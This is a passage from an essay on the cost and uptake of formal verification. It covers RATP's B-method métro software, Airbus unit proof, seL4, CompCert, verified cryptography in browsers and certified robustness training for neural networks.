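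*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), also by Kama and Kaivola, reports that Intel had verified the execution engines of virtually all its Core processors for two decades. Those proofs showed that the arithmetic was correct, but the specification did not cover secrecy. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that read secrets from traces a processor leaves behind as it works. Intel's engineers then reused their verification tools to look for leaks and found previously unknown potential ones.

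### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

RATP's interest in proof began in the late 1980s, when it was computerising train control on line A of the RER commuter network to carry 25% more traffic without lowering safety. Engineers made a mathematical model of the program after it had been written. Bonvoisin (2017) says in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* that they found and corrected about 20 unsafe scenarios before the system opened in 1989. Checking the whole system took about 100 person-years. RATP decided to use formal methods systematically, and worked with the national railway and suppliers on an industrial tool for the B method, which the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial had created.

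With B, developers prove the program as they write it. They start with a simple model and a rule that must always hold, such as "if the doors are open, the speed is zero". For each operation, such as opening the doors or starting the train, the tool generates a statement that if the rule holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. The developers must prove this statement, which they can't do for an operation that opens the doors without checking the speed. They then add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new version does only what the simpler one allowed. The last version is close enough to ordinary code for a program to translate it into Ada.

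Line 14 opened in October 1998 with no drivers. Its proved software runs and stops the trains and opens the train and platform doors. Woodcock and colleagues give these figures for the line and for a driverless shuttle that followed at Roissy airport in 2007.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
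| Share that needed a person's help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Work on those proofs, in person-months | 7.1 | 4.6 |

(Bonvoisin counts 150,000 lines of Ada for line 14.) The tool did more than 90% of the proofs by itself. People had to guide it through about 2,250 proofs for line 14. At $800 a day, that labour cost under $120,000, or less than $1.50 per line of Ada. This is far below the base case of $400 a line, but it leaves out the work of writing 115,000 lines of B.

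The developers ran no unit tests, which check each small piece of a program by itself. Instead, they ran a few tests of the whole system, all of which succeeded. Woodcock and colleagues report that this cut overall costs significantly. The developers used the B method only for the safety-critical third of the software.

Published accounts record no bugs in the proved software after the proof was complete, either in validation or in service. ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) credits the method with more than 25 years of reliability. ClearSy sells the B tool, and the RATP manager it quotes made a slightly weaker claim in 1998, calling the software "almost perfect the first time". But a serious failure on a driverless métro, such as doors opening between stations, would be hard to conceal. The record is good evidence that the software works, but it doesn't show that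 a well-tested program would have done worse.

The verifiers had trouble communicating with the railway's own engineers from the start. On the RER project, the signalling engineers could not read the formal specification, so the verifiers wrote a description in French for them to check. At Roissy, the company adapted requirements from a simpler shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and developers found several problems in them only when they built the B model.

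### Airbus and the certification rules

Aircraft makers cannot sell an airliner until the authorities have certified it, which requires its software to follow a standard called DO-178. Under this standard, engineers write down what every small piece of code must do and then show that it does so. From 1994 to 2012, they usually showed this with unit tests. Moy and Ledinot (2013) state in *Testing or Formal Verification* that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work.

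They also report that, since the 1992 version of the standard, DO-178B, no deaths have been caused by software that failed to meet its written requirements. Δp was therefore so close to zero that Airbus could hardly justify proof by the crashes it would prevent. The attraction had to be a cheaper way to reach the safety level already required.

Airbus started using *unit proof* in 2002. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes the technique in detail. An engineer writes the requirements for each function in logic, as conditions on its inputs and outputs. Once someone has written the function in C, a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the code meets these conditions, and an engineer helps when the tool can't complete the proof. Airbus used the technique on parts of the software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

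DO-178B did not provide for this, so Airbus had to get the authorities to accept it as an alternative method. Late in 2011 the standard's publishers issued a new version, DO-178C, with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. From then on, aircraft makers could count proof towards certification in place of certain tests. Military Embedded Systems notes that the supplement includes the A380 work as an example.

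DO-333 replaces test coverage with other checks when a company relies on proof. A company that relies on tests must measure whether they exercise all the code, because a gap may reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that no requirement calls for. A proof does not run the code, so there is no coverage to measure. Instead, the company must prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proofs. It must also show that the requirements determine the output for every possible input, and that no output depends on data it should not depend on. Reviewers must look for unreachable code by hand, since no practical tool can find all of it. A company that proves properties of its source code must also show that the compiler preserves them. Airbus later adopted a verified compiler, CompCert, for this purpose.

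Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof at Airbus took less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra checks, mainly because it made maintenance easier, but they give no figure. They do give figures for Dassault-Aviation, which tried proof on the flight controls of its Falcon business jets as a replacement for human analysis rather than tests. Setting up the proof took about a person-month, as much as the manual check it replaced, so Dassault saved nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one.

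Both authors' employers had an interest in the method. *Formalise to automate* (2018), a later account from inside Airbus by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, is more sober. It puts verification at about 70% of the cost of avionics software and describes the effect of formal techniques on efficiency as "limited so far". Fully formal development was still not quite practical for most products. Airbus's new process aims to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% and lets engineers choose proof or testing for each function. They use proof where the code is simple enough for it to be automatic and very cheap, and test elsewhere.

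### The 2009 survey

Successes like these get written up, so they cannot show how formal projects usually turn out. Woodcock and colleagues tried to find out with a questionnaire covering 62 projects that they knew had used formal methods, from publications, mailing lists and personal experience. A project member answered for 56 of them, and the researchers filled in the other six from the literature.

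| Effect of formal methods on | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

Everyone who answered the survey had worked on a project that chose formal methods, and Woodcock and colleagues acknowledge that people whose projects had gone badly had less reason to reply. None of the respondents ruled out using a similar method again. The survey had no comparison group, and one respondent admitted basing an assumption of lower maintenance costs on "hypothetically assumed fault rates". The term "formal methods" also covers much besides proof, including writing a precise specification without proving anything about it.

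The cost figures are especially shaky. In an earlier draft, *Verification and Formal Methods* (2009), only 10% of the 54 responses gave a view on cost, with 4% reporting a saving and 6% an increase. That is about two projects with savings, against 23 in the later version. The later version has only eight more projects, so at least 13 of the original answers must have changed category. The 92% for quality is the same in both versions. At most, the survey shows that people who used formal methods were pleased with the product and seldom measured what the methods had cost them. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, 2024) gathers testimonies from a wider range of industries, including chip-making machinery and cloud security, but these also come from people who use the methods.

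### What a narrow AI tool would have in common with them

The makers and operators in this section had specifications that changed slowly. New Intel processors have to run old programs, and the rule that a train must never move with its doors open does not change. Aviation rules already obliged engineers to write detailed requirements, so Airbus would have done much of the specification work anyway.

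They also stood to lose their own money. Intel paid for the recall, and RATP runs the trains whose control system it ordered. A British bank faced the same risk with Mondex, an electronic-cash card it developed in the 1990s, because anyone who broke the card's security could have counterfeited money. The bank therefore chose the highest security grade then available in Europe, which required a proof. The 200-page proof, done by hand, exposed a flaw in one of the card's protocols, and the bank changed the design. The lemons problem did not arise, because the organisation that paid for the proof could judge it, or hire people who could, and did not need to persuade a customer.

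Someone with authority also allowed proof to replace other work. The certification authority allowed this for Airbus, while Intel had no regulator to satisfy and its own managers decided. On LOCK, by contrast, the proofs were done in addition to all the other work.

A compression program such as lean-zip has a stable specification, since file formats rarely change, but it has little else in common with a Pentium. If it fails, the users lose their data, while the maker can issue a patch within days. No authority requires it to pass tests that a proof could replace.

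An insulin pump with a proved dose limit comes closer to these cases. The limit is easy to state, a recall would be expensive for the manufacturer, and medical regulators already require evidence of safety. If regulators accepted the proof in place of some software testing, the savings could cover its cost, as they did at Airbus. The maker of a program that reads chest X-rays may face the same regulators and risk of recall, but it has no specification of pneumonia against which to prove the program correct.

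## Verified kernels, compilers and cryptography: cost, speed and uptake, 2005–2022

Intel, RATP and Airbus verified parts of products they already made. From the mid-2000s, academic groups verified whole general-purpose programs and then looked for users. The two best documented are seL4, an operating-system kernel from Sydney, and CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute Inria. Both teams published speed measurements, and the seL4 team also published the cost of its proof.

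### The price of seL4

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine, so one bug in it can do any amount of damage. The Linux kernel has about 20 million lines of code, including file systems, network code and device drivers. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which shares out the hardware, passes messages between programs, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs outside the kernel. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, when the team finished the first proof. That proof covered 7,500 of those lines and was 200,000 lines long.

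In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe writing a specification of every kernel operation, a prototype in Haskell, and a C version by hand. They first proved that the prototype did only what the specification allowed, and then that the C code did only what the prototype did. The first proof took eight person-years, 80% of which went on invariants, which are rules that hold before and after every operation. The second proof took just under three person-years.

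Student projects and an early port to Intel processors had already exposed 16 bugs in the C code. The second stage of the proof found another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or changes made in one place but forgotten in another. On ARM processors, for example, the interrupt controller returns hexadecimal FF when no interrupt is waiting, but one piece of code checked for a null value. Many of these slips could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In *Security Is No Excuse for Poor Performance!* (2022), Gernot Heiser, who led the group, reports about 300 more bugs in the design and the specification. He also calls the earlier testing "shallow", so these numbers don't show how serious testing would have compared with the proof.

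Published costs vary by about a factor of two even when they cover nearly the same work. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gave an early estimate of $700 a line, while the 2014 paper gives $362.

| Estimate | What it covers | Person-years | Dollars per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | Whole project, with tools and abandoned work | 25 | 700 |
| Klein | Proof of the kernel alone | 12 | Under 350 |
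| Klein | A repeat by the same team | 8–10 | About 230 |
| Klein and colleagues | Kernel, tools and proof | 22.7 | 362 |
| Klein and colleagues | A new kernel and its proof, using the existing tools | 8 | 127 |

The difference in person-years explains little of the gap. Each person-year adds $28 to the cost of a line in Klein's early figures and $16 in the later ones, so the 2014 paper must have assumed cheaper staff or divided by more lines. The two figures near $350 are similar by coincidence, since one excludes the tools and the other includes nine person-years of work on them. At the base case's $800 a day and 220 days a year, 22.7 person-years cost almost exactly the $4 million it allows for a proof.

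Writing the seL4 kernel without the proof took 2.2 person-years, so the proof multiplied the effort by about ten. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel and its proof would take less work, eight person-years in total, which is twice what a standard costing tool predicts for a kernel of that size with no proof. Heiser's 2022 chart puts the cost per line of code at $100 to $150 for Pistachio, an unverified microkernel from a similar university group, $400 for seL4, and $1,000 for INTEGRITY, a commercial kernel built for high-security work.

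That last figure is an industry rule of thumb for level 6 of the seven levels in the Common Criteria, the scheme that replaced the Orange Book. The seL4 team's first paper gave it as $10,000, which Klein and colleagues later called "an embarrassing typo". It covers design, evaluation and certification, whereas the $362 for seL4 includes no certificate, and Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair. But level 6 requires much weaker evidence than a proof of the code. A buyer who needed high assurance could reasonably have seen seL4 as a bargain, though most buyers were choosing between seL4 and something more like Pistachio.

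### Changing code after the proof

The base case includes the cost of maintaining the proof, which seL4's records show is hard to predict. Klein and colleagues describe several changes to the kernel.

| Change | Time to design and write | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| A new system call that runs several existing ones together | 1 day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
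| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not given | About 1 person-year |

The reply permissions changed less than 5% of the code, but verifying them took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel had let programs create and delete permissions only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on this. The new permissions appeared and disappeared with every message, so the team had to prove those conditions again along many new paths through the code, and some of the conditions turned out to be false. However, Klein and colleagues point out that they no longer have to spend time fixing implementation bugs.

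Proofs also lag behind new hardware and features. Proofcraft (2026), where Klein is chief scientist, finished seL4's correctness proof for 64-bit ARM processors in 2024. It proved in 2025 that programs cannot alter each other's data without permission, and in August 2026 that they cannot learn it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. In June 2026 the company completed a proof, for RISC-V processors, of a version of seL4 that controls how much processor time each program gets. The designers of that feature had published it in 2018. Developers of an unverified kernel could have shipped the feature as soon as it passed their tests.

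### A falling price, for different programs

Gligor, Perrig and Basin, in *Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security*, describe a fall in the cost of verified code, starting from $362 a line for seL4. A smaller kernel for separating input and output devices cost about $225 a line. Ironclad, a set of server applications that Microsoft researchers verified down to the machine code, cost $128. EverCrypt, a cryptographic library, cost under $40.

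Gligor and colleagues acknowledge that the programs differ, and the differences probably account for much of the fall in cost. Ironclad cost almost exactly what the seL4 team expected to pay for a second kernel once its tools were built. EverCrypt is mostly arithmetic with exact published standards, which is much easier to specify and prove automatically than a kernel whose parts all depend on one another. The series shows that some useful programs had become cheap to prove by about 2020, but it doesn't show that anyone could have proved seL4 for $40 a line.

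Gligor and colleagues then use the figure of $40 per line to argue that a software maker could recover the cost of proof in a very small market. In their example, a typical American company suffers three breaches a year at $2.9 million each, or $8.7 million in all. That would pay for proofs of three components of 72,500 lines each. If a large product has 1,994 exploitable weaknesses and the proofs remove three of them, they take the chance of a breach to fall by 3/1,991, or about 0.15%. Each company would then save about $13,000 a year, and 332 companies together would save $8.7 million in two years.

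How much a proof saves depends on how attackers respond. If they switch to another weakness when one is removed, the company still has three breaches a year and the proof has saved it nothing. The case for verifying a component is stronger if attackers cannot avoid it. For example, a kernel that separates programs from each other can limit the damage whichever program the attacker gets into first.

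### How fast is seL4?

Programs on a microkernel work together by sending messages, so the time per message is the most important measure of its speed. On one ARM processor, the verified version of seL4 took 227 processor cycles to deliver a message. OKL4, a related unverified kernel with hand-written assembly code for messaging, took 206. The seL4 team's own fastest unverified version took 188, so the verified version needed 21% more cycles. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but they did not think every small gain was worth the work.

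Part of the message code's original speed came from mistakes. The code took 224 cycles before the team tried to prove it correct. The proof exposed a few rare cases that the code handled wrongly, and the extra checks raised the time to 259 cycles. Further tuning then lowered it again.

seL4 does very well against kernels from other groups. Heiser cites independent measurements on Intel-type processors in which a message and its reply took 986 cycles on seL4, 2,717 on the research kernel Fiasco.OC and 8,157 on Google's Zircon. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, also puts seL4 at more than five times the speed of CertiKOS, another verified kernel. These figures show that a verified kernel can be very fast, but they can't isolate the effect of the proof, because the kernels have different designs. Heiser's group had also been building fast microkernels for 15 years.

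The clearest penalty of verification was slower response time. A controller for a machine or vehicle may need the kernel to react to a signal within a guaranteed time. For seL4, that limit was 481 microseconds. The team calculated that it could reach about 60 without the requirement for proof, compared with 41 for QNX, a commercial rival. To react sooner, the kernel would have to pause partway through its longer operations. Each pause would leave data half-finished, and the team would have to work out and prove new invariants for that state, so it accepted the delay. Buyers who wanted a fully verified kernel also could not run it on several processor cores at once, because the proofs still did not cover this in 2022.

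### CompCert against GCC

CompCert compiles C into machine code and has a proof, checked in Rocq, that the compiled code behaves as the source program prescribes. Its main free competitor, GCC, has no such proof but optimises more aggressively. Users choose how much GCC optimises, from no optimisation up to level 3.

| CompCert's code compared with | Result | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| GCC without optimisation | At least twice as fast | CompCert |
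| GCC at level 1 | About 90% of the speed | CompCert |
| GCC at level 2 | 10% more cycles on average | Monniaux (2023), in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* |
| GCC at level 3 | 20% slower | AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* |

The processors differ from row to row, and AbsInt has a commercial interest in CompCert, which it sells. Monniaux tested a version of CompCert with extra optimisations. The programs it compiled took anywhere from 23% fewer cycles to 87% more than those compiled with GCC, so the average is a poor guide to how any one program will perform.

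CompCert can make a buyer's software faster or slower, depending on what the buyer used before. Makers of the most critical flight-control software traditionally left optimisation off so that the machine code would follow predictable patterns. Blazy and Leroy evaluated CompCert for such software because its proof could justify turning optimisation on. For these buyers, code compiled with CompCert runs roughly twice as fast as their unoptimised code, and the term g in the break-even condition becomes negative. A company that already uses GCC at level 3 would lose a fifth of its software's speed, and it has probably never noticed the risk that CompCert removes.

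Uptake has followed the same division. AbsInt lists another customer besides Airbus, in the energy industry, that saved time and money with CompCert. A German research project used CompCert for a system that warns pilots about high ground. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) describes CompCert's moderate optimisation as "dissuasive" outside such fields.

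Even the seL4 team chose not to use CompCert. According to a reply on the project's forum, *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, CompCert made the kernel slower, and its proof used a different logic from seL4's, so the two would not have joined into one complete proof. The team kept GCC and built a tool that proves, after each compilation, that the machine code matches the C. The tool took about two person-years to build and gives users GCC's speed without requiring them to trust GCC.

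### Cryptography that nobody had to choose

Verified cryptography reached far more people than either seL4 or CompCert. When a browser opens a secure connection, the two computers first agree on a secret key, often with a method called Curve25519. The method multiplies 255-bit numbers, which are too large for a 64-bit processor to handle in one piece, just as the factorial of 30 was too large for OCaml's integers. Programmers usually split each number into five 51-bit pieces, which leaves spare room in each 64-bit word, and carry the overflow from one piece to the next. A missed carry may affect so few inputs that random tests never reveal it.

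HACL\* is a cryptographic library from researchers at Inria and Microsoft. Its developers proved the code correct in a language called F\* and then translated it automatically into C. In 2017 they reported that it matched the fastest plain C code in two leading libraries, OpenSSL and libsodium. The best hand-tuned assembly code was 1.1 to 5.7 times faster. Fiat-Crypto's developers at MIT wrote a general method for cryptographic arithmetic and proved it correct once. A program then specialised the method for each size of number and processor, which experts had previously done by hand. The resulting code was about as fast as the best known C code.

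Mozilla put HACL\*'s version of Curve25519 into Firefox in 2017. Google added code from Fiat-Crypto to BoringSSL, the cryptographic library that Chrome uses, and Linux developers later added versions of Curve25519 from both HACL\* and Fiat-Crypto to the kernel. The new code accepted the same inputs and gave the same outputs as the code it replaced, so browser makers could swap it in without redesigning anything. Most people who use these browsers don't know that they contain verified code.

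Nearly every term in the break-even condition favoured the proof. Even a $4 million proof costs only four cents per user for a browser with 100 million users, and here research funders had already paid most of the cost. The replacement was no slower, so g was close to zero. A few cryptographers at Mozilla and Google could judge the theorem on buyers' behalf, so buyers did not have to understand it.

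Amazon had similar advantages in its cloud business. It runs its own services, so it suffers when one fails, and it can spread the cost of a specialist team over a huge number of customers. From 2011 its engineers described the designs of some services in a language called TLA+ and had a program search for sequences of events that would break them. In the database service DynamoDB, the search found a fault that took at least 35 steps to appear. These searches checked the design in limited cases and did not prove the code correct. Amazon paid for proofs about its most sensitive code, such as Galois's work on its cryptographic library.

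Amazon also made automated reasoning a feature for customers. A company that stores files in Amazon's cloud writes rules about who may read them, and a mistake can expose the files to everyone on the internet. A tool called Zelkova translates the rules into logic and uses an automatic solver to check whether any outsider could get access. The customer learns whether its files are exposed without needing to see a proof. By 2022 Amazon was running about a billion of these checks a day.

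### A helicopter as a subsidised trial

The largest public test of seL4 came in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its most ambitious vehicle was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 DARPA hired professional hackers to attack the original version, and they gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere.

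*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) describes how the team then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer in steps. Its software had been one large program running on Linux. Engineers first put it all inside a virtual machine (as on Digital's VAX kernel) on top of seL4. This step by itself made nothing safer. They then moved the camera software into a second virtual machine and the network code into a separate component. Finally, they rewrote the most important functions, including encryption and communication with the ground, to run directly on seL4. Boeing's own engineers did most of this work.

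In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The hackers had seen all the code, and the team had given them full control of the virtual machine that ran the camera. They could disable the camera's computer but not affect the flight. In 2021 DARPA took a small drone with the same kind of protection to the hacking convention DEF CON and invited people to steal it. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*, nobody succeeded.

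Attacking a real helicopter before and after the changes gives much better evidence than a count of bugs, but the experiment can't show how much the proof was worth, because the team changed two things at once. It divided the software into separate parts and put a verified kernel underneath to keep them apart. Nobody attacked a version with the same division and an unverified microkernel. Heiser cites a study of critical security holes in Linux, which found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical. Those gains come from the design and don't require a proof. The proof adds assurance that the barriers between the parts have no holes.

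The 2018 article also concludes that engineers could now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing, but it gives no figures for the helicopter and no budget for the programme. The seL4 Foundation lists both the helicopter and the drone as technology demonstrations. Its published examples include no Boeing aircraft in production, though it says that many uses of seL4 are secret.

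### Who uses seL4, and who doesn't

Just before seL4 became free and open source in 2014, the defence company General Dynamics already had earlier, unverified kernels from the same Sydney group in more than 2 billion mobile and embedded devices. In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) said the company planned to do the same with seL4, and declared that "affordability is no longer a barrier to security".

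Nothing on that scale has become public. The seL4 Foundation's examples of commercial products include a voice system for air traffic controllers, an operating system for connected devices from Kry10, and a design tool from DornerWorks. Heiser adds a secure communication device that the Australian and British armed forces use. Meanwhile, an unverified relative of seL4 runs in the security chip of recent iPhones.

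seL4's biggest known customer is the Chinese carmaker NIO. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) reports that a system based on seL4 went into mass production in September 2024 in the ONVO L60, where it handles vehicle body functions. NIO's figure of more than 600,000 cars covers all of its SkyOS software, most of which does not use seL4. *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (ChinaEVHome, 2025) lists SkyOS, which has four different kernels, in all three of NIO's brands as of September 2025.

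NIO's experience suggests why others did not adopt seL4. NIO got the proof for free, but it had to build the parts of an operating system that a microkernel leaves out, such as file storage, networking and memory management. It started in 2021 with two or three people and struggled to find developers with the right experience. The team grew to about 40 before the car went on sale. If it averaged 20 people from 2022 to 2024, it put in about 40 person-years, nearly twice the effort that went into seL4 and its proof.

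Heiser reaches much the same diagnosis. He calls seL4 the "assembly language of operating systems", powerful but too primitive for most people to build on directly. In a keynote, Heiser (2025) listed the obstacles of its first decade. Good design on seL4 needed expertise that was rare outside his group, the process for building a system was arcane, and the community he had counted on to write a secure operating system never did. His group has since written its own, LionsOS, and designed it so that more of it could be verified later (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025, *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*).

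These problems have little to do with the cost of proof. Digital's VAX kernel had a similar problem because it lacked the Ethernet connection that customers wanted, but seL4 lacked nearly everything a customer would recognise as an operating system. The browser makers did not have these problems because they were replacing a small part of a complete product.

### Regehr's doubts and Heiser's forecast

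In the early 2010s Regehr thought verification still cost too much for its benefit. He guessed that it made projects such as seL4 and CompCert well over ten times as expensive to develop. He also thought people placed little value on correctness, since nearly everyone turned on compiler optimisation even though it made compiler bugs more likely. Aviation was the only exception he knew of. He expected verified software to spread only if it matched the speed and features of its rivals, and to spread first where programs were small, easy to specify and slow to change, such as cryptography, compression and the software that runs virtual machines.

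Heiser was more hopeful, arguing in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that the remaining cost gap was a factor of two or three and that his group could close it within a few years. The plan relied on Cogent, a restricted programming language whose compiler produces C code along with a proof that the C does the same thing as the Cogent program. People then have to prove only that the Cogent program meets its specification, which is easier because the language rules out many kinds of mistake.

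The group tried this on two file system operations totalling about 500 lines of Cogent. The proof took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser warned against reading too much into such a small sample. The file system also used about twice as much processor capacity as a version hand-written in C, which he considered a problem to fix.

Regehr's forecast has held up better than Heiser's. Cryptography spread roughly under the conditions he described, and CompCert found its customers in aviation. Regehr had also wondered why nobody had verified gzip, a common compression program, and suspected that such work would be too dull for researchers and unprofitable for companies. Neither obstacle stopped the AI agents that wrote lean-zip in 2026. Heiser had expected verified software to match the price of ordinary software within a few years, but the gap did not close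 in that time. His own chart in 2022 still showed seL4 costing roughly three to four times as much per line as Pistachio. The chart used the cost of the original kernel, so it doesn't rule out cheaper proofs for newer programs, but it included no verified software at the price he had promised.

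## Proofs about neural networks and the accuracy they cost, 2017–2026

Proofs for compilers and cryptography took years, but researchers had a specification to prove the software against. Neural networks that spot pedestrians or read X-rays have no such specification, so researchers prove narrower properties of them. Even that usually requires training a less accurate network.

### A substitute for "pedestrian"

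The usual substitute is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input leave the network's answer correct. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, express it as a condition on the scores that the network gives to the possible answers. In slightly simpler notation:

S(x′, y) > S(x′, k) for every k ≠ y and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

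Here x is a picture, written as a list of brightness values, and y is the correct answer, which a person has supplied. The correct answer must score higher than each wrong answer k for every altered picture x′ in which no value differs from the original by more than ε.

CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 10,000 test pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Researchers often set ε to 2/255, which lets each value rise or fall by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each value then has about five options, so one picture has too many altered versions to test, a number more than 2,100 digits long.

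The formula still leaves out most of what a buyer cares about, such as whether the network recognises a frog seen from the side, a frog in fog or a different frog. It also requires knowing the correct answer in advance. The new pictures a product has to classify are unlabelled, so the most anyone can prove is that small changes to them would not alter the network's answer.

### Interval bounds by hand

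*Interval bound propagation* takes the least computation of any way to attempt such a proof. It replaces each number with a range and passes the ranges through the network one layer at a time. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), this takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, and each can change by up to ε = 1. Then x₁ lies between 3 and 5, and x₂ between 0 and 2. The first layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, so a lies between 3 + 0 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7, and b between 3 − 2 = 1 and 5 − 0 = 5. The network then applies a *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. It has no effect here because neither a nor b can be negative.

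The second layer computes the scores, a + b for "frog" and a − b for "aeroplane". From the ranges of a and b, the frog score lies between 3 + 1 = 4 and 7 + 5 = 12, and the aeroplane score between 3 − 5 = −2 and 7 − 1 = 6. The method cannot rule out a frog score of 4 and an aeroplane score of 6 for the same image, so the proof fails.

But the network's answer is safe, because the frog score a + b equals 2x₁, which lies between 6 and 10, and the aeroplane score equals 2x₂, which lies between 0 and 4. The frog score could reach the method's upper limit of 12 only if x₂ were both 2 (to make a as large as 7) and 0 (to make b as large as 5). The method allowed this impossible combination because it stored separate ranges for a and b, without recording that both depend on x₂.

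The error grows with depth. This table shows the first output of each layer if the scores go through a ReLU and the same two layers again.

| Layer | True range | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| 2 | 6 to 10 | 4 to 12 |
| 3 | 6 to 14 | 4 to 18 |
| 4 | 12 to 20 | 4 to 30 |

After four layers the range is more than three times too wide. Better verifiers keep a formula for each number in terms of the inputs, which would have recovered 2x₁ here. They also split a hard problem into cases. For example, if x₂ lies between 0 and 1, even plain interval bounds put the frog score at 5 or more and the aeroplane score at 4 or less, which settles that half. But every split can double the number of cases. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the time needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the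 size of the network.

The alternative is to change the network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that interval bounds can be very loose on an ordinary network, but that a network can learn to make them tight. *Certified training* penalises the network for every wrong answer that its interval bounds fail to rule out. These crude bounds work better for training than more precise ones. According to research cited by Melis and colleagues, this is because the precise bounds make the training objective prone to sudden jumps and hard to optimise.

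### What certified training costs

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the network gets right and that a verifier can prove it will still get right after any change up to ε. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with ε at 2/255. The first pair comes from Melis and colleagues, who trained a "teacher" network on pictures altered to fool it, then a "student" of the same design that learned partly from the teacher and partly from interval bounds. The second pair comes from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on an annual contest between verifiers.

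| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a standard set of attacks | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained on attacks | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| Student, trained for proof | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Competition network, trained for proof | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
| Wider competition network | 85.37% | – | 60.28% |

Networks with no robustness training passed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 around 2020. They were much larger and were trained on many extra pictures, so only part of the gap between 99% and 83.54% comes from making the network provable. The teacher is a fairer comparison because it has the same design as the student, and it is 9.46 percentage points more accurate. The teacher's "about 0%" comes from only ten pictures, and the verifier reached a verdict on none of them within 1,000 seconds. De Palma tried 500 pictures on a similar teacher and certified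 1.2%, compared with 64.4% for the student.

The teacher also does better than the student under the attacks tried so far, so a buyer would prefer the student only out of fear of a stronger, untried attack. Suppose such an attack always fools the teacher, and attackers use it on a share p of the pictures. The teacher is then right on 88.67 × (1 − p) per cent of pictures, and the student on at least 79.21 × (1 − p) + 65.08 × p. The two are equal when p is about 0.127, so attackers would have to tamper with about one picture in eight before the student made fewer mistakes. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one picture in 700.

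The size of the penalty depends on the task. On MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, Melis and colleagues' student network lost only 0.22 points of accuracy and reached a certified accuracy of 98.53%. On CIFAR-10, with a larger ε of 8/255, the student lost almost 20 points, leaving it with 53.69% ordinary and 35.84% certified accuracy. A maker of machines that read postcodes might accept the MNIST loss, but it is hard to think of a customer who would accept the loss on CIFAR-10.

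Certified accuracy can also understate how good a network is. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the pictures for the narrower competition network and 14.33% for the wider one. If all of those pictures were safe, the wider network's certified accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the narrower. The wider network is more accurate and may be more robust, yet a buyer who went by certified accuracy would choose the narrower one. Across six such networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts, after 1,000 seconds each. Run one after another, those attempts would take nearly 35 days. Researchers need powerful hardware for this work, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors in each machine.

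### The 2026 competition

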